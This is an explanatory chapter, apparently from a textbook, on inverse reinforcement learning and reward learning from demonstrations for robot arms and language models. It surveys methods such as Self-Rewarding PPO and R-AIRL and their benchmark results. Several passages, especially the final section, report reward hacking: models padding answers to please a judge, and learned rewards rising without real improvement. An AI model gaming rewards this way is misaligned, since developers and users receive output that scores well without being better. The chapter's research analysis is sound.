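For the real arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. (MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* mentions 50 demonstrations, which appears to be the number of preferences.) On preferences absent from the training data, following the learned reward lost 44.8% less value than with the earlier method, or 59.4% less with perfect marks. Hwang and colleagues calculated this loss by letting each reward choose from a fixed set of test trajectories,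 so a reward that was seriously wrong about other trajectories could still score well.

Unlike the Google Maps study, this one tests whether the method recovers the reward, at least well enough to rank trajectories, and whether what it learns transfers to new instructions and arrangements of objects. This was possible because the researchers chose the preferences and told the experts which ones to demonstrate. It would take a different experiment to answer the harder question of whether the method would recover what an untrained owner wants, including things she neither says nor demonstrates.

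## Learning rewards from demonstrations for language models

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a vast collection of documents, then train it further to imitate good answers to prompts, which people can write. These pairs of prompts and answers are demonstrations, so one can ask what reward function would explain them.

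### Text as a decision process

The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition adds that token to the text, so it is deterministic and known. The episode ends when the model generates an end token or reaches a length limit. Researchers usually set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, since a mistake in the last line of a calculation matters as much as one in the first.

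Planning over all the states is infeasible. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives Llama 3's vocabulary size as 128,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{511}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. But a text can arise in only one way, by adding its tokens in order, so the states form a tree. Because of this structure, the soft Bellman equations make the probability of a whole answer proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

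Demonstrations can therefore show how the total rewards of different answers to a prompt compare, but not how each total is divided among the tokens. Moving all of an answer's reward to its last token leads to the same behaviour. This is another case of potential shaping. It does less harm here than at the driver's rebuilt junction, because adding a token always changes the state in the same way. The shaping can matter when the model uses tools or talks with a person, since tool outputs and the person's replies also become part of the state.

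### Fine-tuning as behaviour cloning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the standard way to train on demonstrations, minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

summed over the demonstrations, where $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer. This is behaviour cloning with the text so far as the state, and its forward KL divergence pushes the model to cover every kind of answer in the data.

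Like the cloned driver near the kerb, a fine-tuned model that makes a mistake has to continue from a state that may not be in the data. Zeng and colleagues cite the quadratic growth of cloning's errors with sequence length as a reason to prefer IRL. They also describe a recent proof that cloning's guarantees do not get worse for longer sequences if training minimises this loss exactly, a condition nobody can ensure for a neural network.

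### A reward inside the fine-tuned model

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that SFT is already a form of IRL. They start from IQ-Learn, which searches over action values $Q$ and reads off the reward $Q(s_t,a_t) - V_Q(s_{t+1})$. Without a penalty on rewards, IQ-Learn's objective for a demonstrated answer of $T$ tokens is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[Q(s_t,a_t) - V_Q(s_{t+1})\right] - V_Q(s_1).$$

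The value after the last token is zero, and pairing each remaining value with the action value from the same state gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[Q(s_t,a_t) - V_Q(s_t)\right] = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_Q(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Maximising this is the same as minimising the SFT loss, with the model's raw output scores as the action values.

The proof is correct, but without the penalty, IQ-Learn reduces to behaviour cloning in any environment. Behaviour cloning determines the action values in each state only up to an added constant, so the fine-tuned model does not determine a unique reward for each token.

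Li and colleagues avoid estimating $V$ by using $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s)$ as the reward. This differs only by shaping from any other reward that fits the model. They also prove that the error in the reward is at most the error in the occupancy measure divided by the strength of the penalty. The bound doesn't apply without a penalty, which is the case where SFT and IQ-Learn coincide. The proof also assumes that the learner matches the demonstrations exactly at the solution, which would make the reward zero everywhere if the penalty is squared.

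The fine-tuned model is already the best policy for this reward plus an entropy bonus of weight 1. Further training can change it only by optimizing the reward more strongly than the demonstrators did under the softmax model.

Pursuing $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ directly has an obvious flaw. Log probabilities are never positive, so each extra token lowers the total. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores −1.05 and a 100-token answer −10.5. The paper therefore subtracts the log probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

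$$\hat r(s,a) = \log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log\pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s).$$

The method rewards tokens that became more likely in the second half of training. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, adjusts each token's probability according to the rewards that come after it.

The demonstrations were 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a dataset that includes many answers written by other language models. GPT-4o (2024) compared the new answers with those of the fine-tuned model, so a 50% win rate would mean no change. MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10.

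| Model | AlpacaEval wins | Arena-Hard wins | LIMA wins | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 5.74, 6.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% | 6.83, 7.29 |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 5.23, 5.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 66.7% | 58.9% | 66.8% | 5.32, 5.54 |

Without the halfway copy, the win rates fell to between 40.3% and 50.6%. On three of the models, giving the whole reward at the end of the answer worked nearly as well as giving it token by token, but it failed on Mistral. REINFORCE makes the same update in expectation either way, so the failure probably reflects noisier training. The results show that the reward can improve small open models, but they don't test whether it describes what the demonstrators wanted.

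### Self-Rewarding PPO

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, use a similar reward, but compare the fine-tuned model with the base model from before any fine-tuning:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}.$$

They optimise the reward with PPO and a KL penalty of strength 0.2 or 0.5 for moving away from a reference model. Suppose the base model opens politely in 50% of its answers and the fine-tuned model in 60%. If the reference is the fine-tuned model, the best policy opens politely 77% of the time with the stronger penalty and 92% with the weaker one. The method thus extends whatever change fine-tuning made, good or bad. It can also use prompts that have no written answer.

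In the main test, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B (2023) on 326,000 examples and then ran PPO on prompts from another dataset. The average over four benchmarks was 21.81 for the base model, 29.96 after SFT and 32.43 after PPO. Tripling the number of SFT passes instead of running PPO lowered the average to 24.22. Over nine-tenths of the gain from PPO came from instruction following and chat, and accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 46.47% to 46.93%.

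In a second test, they added 9,000 answers written by GPT-4 (2023) to the fine-tuning data. Here PPO raised mathematics accuracy from 35.18% to 41.39% for Mistral and from 47.31% to 53.22% for Llama 3 8B (2024). The chat results are less convincing because Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 14.29% to 23.48%, but its length-adjusted win rate fell from 19.72% to 19.20%. Mistral showed the same pattern. The most likely explanation is that the models learned to write longer answers, which the judge favoured.

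### Learning the policy and the reward together

Both of these methods freeze the reward before the final round of training. The joint approach that Zeng and colleagues describe keeps updating it. It assumes that the demonstrator maximises a reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which gives

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)},$$

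where $\beta$ is now the strength of the KL penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The aim is to find the reward that makes the demonstrated answers most likely. In each round, the model writes its own answer to a prompt, and the reward update raises the demonstration's score relative to that answer. The model then trains on the new reward, with the KL penalty.

Zeng and colleagues expect such methods to generalise better than SFT because they require the policy to be optimal for some reward. But if the reward can be any function, this requirement excludes almost no policies, because setting $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ makes any policy $\pi$ optimal, provided the reference model gives some probability to every answer $\pi$ can produce. The best fit to the data is then the same as in SFT, so any advantage has to come from restricting the reward function or from how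 training behaves with limited data.

SPIN, a method from 2024, uses exactly this reward, so it needs no separate reward network. In tests by Li and colleagues, it beat the fine-tuned models in 51.4% to 58.7% of comparisons. In the Mistral test by Zhang and colleagues, one round of SPIN lowered the average from 29.96 to 28.29. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because SPIN assumes that the demonstration is always better than the model's own answer, which is sometimes false.

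### Adversarial IRL for reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents Reasoning Adversarial IRL (R-AIRL), which trains its discriminator to allow for solutions that reach the right answer by a different route from the expert's. The good examples are the expert solutions and any of the model's own solutions that reach the expert's answer. The bad examples are the model's solutions that reach a different answer and expert solutions with errors deliberately inserted. This makes it harder for the discriminator to succeed by recognising the expert's style.

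The reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, as in AIRL. Unlike AIRL's discriminator, the discriminator $D$ here is an ordinary classifier that doesn't contain the policy's action probabilities, so AIRL's recovery theorem doesn't apply. The discriminator scores the last token, every fifteenth token or every token. For each problem, the model generates eight solutions, and training makes those with an above-average reward more likely. All the tokens in a solution get the same credit, even when the discriminator scores them separately.

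Fanconi and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedReason) and questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro). People wrote the solutions for GSM8K, and language models wrote them for the other two. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new questions. "Answer check" means ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

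| Data and model | SFT | R-AIRL, last token | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 4B (2025) | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
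| MedReason, Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3 4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

Fanconi and colleagues report that R-AIRL beat SFT in 7 of 9 settings when the best of three scoring schemes is used for each setting. Scoring only the last token also beats SFT in 7 of 9, so the count doesn't depend on picking the best scheme each time. But outside GSM8K, its leads are only 0.4 to 1.7 points, and the 95% intervals overlap. The large gains on GSM8K may partly reflect harm from SFT, since the models had already learned to follow instructions. The comparison leaves out their scores before training, so it doesn't show whether SFT made them worse.

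R-AIRL also depends on the experts' final answers. In a test with a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B (2024), accuracy was 56% when the discriminator used information about whether answers matched the experts' and 31% when it did not. Anyone who has the experts' answers could reward matching answers directly, and the answer check beat R-AIRL in all nine settings. A learned reward makes more sense where answers are hard to compare, as in essays or legal advice, but the study did not test such tasks.

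The reward can also help choose among solutions after training. Picking the highest-reward solution out of 16 for each problem was better than picking one at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came in the setting where training had gone worst.

To test whether the reward could locate errors, the researchers changed one number or operator in a correct GSM8K solution and looked for the largest drop in reward. With scores every 15 tokens, the drop was within seven tokens of the error in up to 86.1% of cases, though chance alone would give about 56%. Scoring every token gave stronger evidence. For Llama, the drop was within one token of the error in 65.8% of cases, against about 12% by chance. But the discriminator had trained on the same kinds of errors, and the paper gives only examples for mistakes that a model makes by itself.

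### Demonstrations and pairwise preferences

Developers usually learn rewards from human preferences instead, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers to a prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula that T-REX uses for ranked trajectories. Zeng and colleagues show that learning from preferences is equivalent to their demonstration-based method if only two answers are possible and the reference model gives them equal probability. In general, people giving demonstrations choose among everything they could have written, while people giving preferences choose between two answers that someone else selected.

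Demonstrations and preferences can disagree. Suppose an expert writes a short explanation 80% of the time and a detailed one 20% of the time. Under a softmax choice model, this implies that the short one has a reward 1.39 higher. But when she sees both, she might pick the detailed one 70% of the time, which implies that its reward is 0.85 higher. Perhaps she values detail but finds it tedious to write. Comparing answers also lets her pick one that is better than any she could write, which demonstrations can't do.

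Preference data also have gaps. If raters have compared only answers A and B, we can't tell from the data how they would rank answer C. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Zeng and colleagues show that DPO's loss can be just as low for a policy that gives C almost all the probability.

There may also be no single reward that matches the combined preferences of several people. Suppose three raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as C, A, B; B, C, A; and A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split in every comparison.

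### Recovering what an existing model was trained to do

An analyst can also treat a finished language model as the demonstrator and infer its training objective. If its developers used a reward with a KL penalty, and training reached the optimum, then the formula for $\pi_r$ gives

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\right].$$

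If the model gives answer A with probability 60% and B with probability 10%, while the reference model gives each of them 20%, the reward for A was $1.79\beta$ higher than for B. If the reference model also gave A 60% and B 10%, the rewards were equal. An analyst who sees only the finished model can't distinguish these cases, and may mistake a habit from pre-training for something the developers rewarded. The analyst also needs the probabilities of whole answers, but can't estimate them by counting outputs, because a long answer may never appear twice. The analyst therefore has to fit a reward model to a sample and rely on it to generalise.

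*Generalist Reward Models*, a 2025 paper by another group, takes a related approach. According to Li and colleagues, it extracts rewards for whole sentences, often from models already trained to follow instructions, and studies how well those rewards carry over to other subjects.

A natural score for a recovered reward is how often it ranks two answers in the same order as human raters or the original reward. A high score shows that it predicts those comparisons, but a different reward might predict them too. Suppose the developers rewarded politeness, and the polite answer is the longer one in 90% of the test pairs. A reward that only favors longer answers would be 90% accurate. To tell the two rewards apart, the analyst needs pairs in which the polite answer is shorter.

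R-AIRL's results show how little such accuracy can say about training. For Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K, the reward that scored every token ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 71.4% of the time, and the last-token reward did so 69.9% of the time. Yet the model trained with the first got 38.4% of new problems right, and the model trained with the second got 85.8%. (The researchers measured each reward on the solutions of the model it had trained, so the comparison isn't exact.)

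### What strong optimisation does to a learned reward

A learned reward can be accurate on ordinary answers and still give high scores to bad ones that nobody has written yet. Training favors high-scoring answers, so it tends to produce these bad ones. As a guarantee against this, Li and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ per token and answers have at most $H$ tokens, then increasing the learned reward by $m$ increases the true reward by at least $m - 2H\varepsilon$. Their length limit was 1,024 tokens, so even with an error of 0.01 per token, the learned reward must increase by more than 20 before the true reward is guaranteed to improve.

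When Zhang and colleagues gave their reward token by token, almost every token had a reward of zero or more, so the model learned to write longer and longer answers, and their quality fell. They fixed this by giving the whole reward at the end token. This doesn't change the total reward for each answer, so long answers that scored well before still do. The change probably worked by altering how PPO learns, and the length-adjusted win rates suggest that some of the incentive to write long answers remained.

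Adversarial training should offer some protection, because the discriminator is repeatedly trained on the model's latest answers and can learn to give low scores to new ways to exploit the reward. This didn't always work in the R-AIRL study. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen 2.5 7B's learned reward could rise during training without a lasting improvement in correct answers, more often when the discriminator scored more tokens. Fanconi and colleagues think the discriminator's mistakes on single tokens made the reward noisy. They limited the damage by checking accuracy on separate questions every 100 steps and keeping the best version of the model, which requires knowing the right answers.
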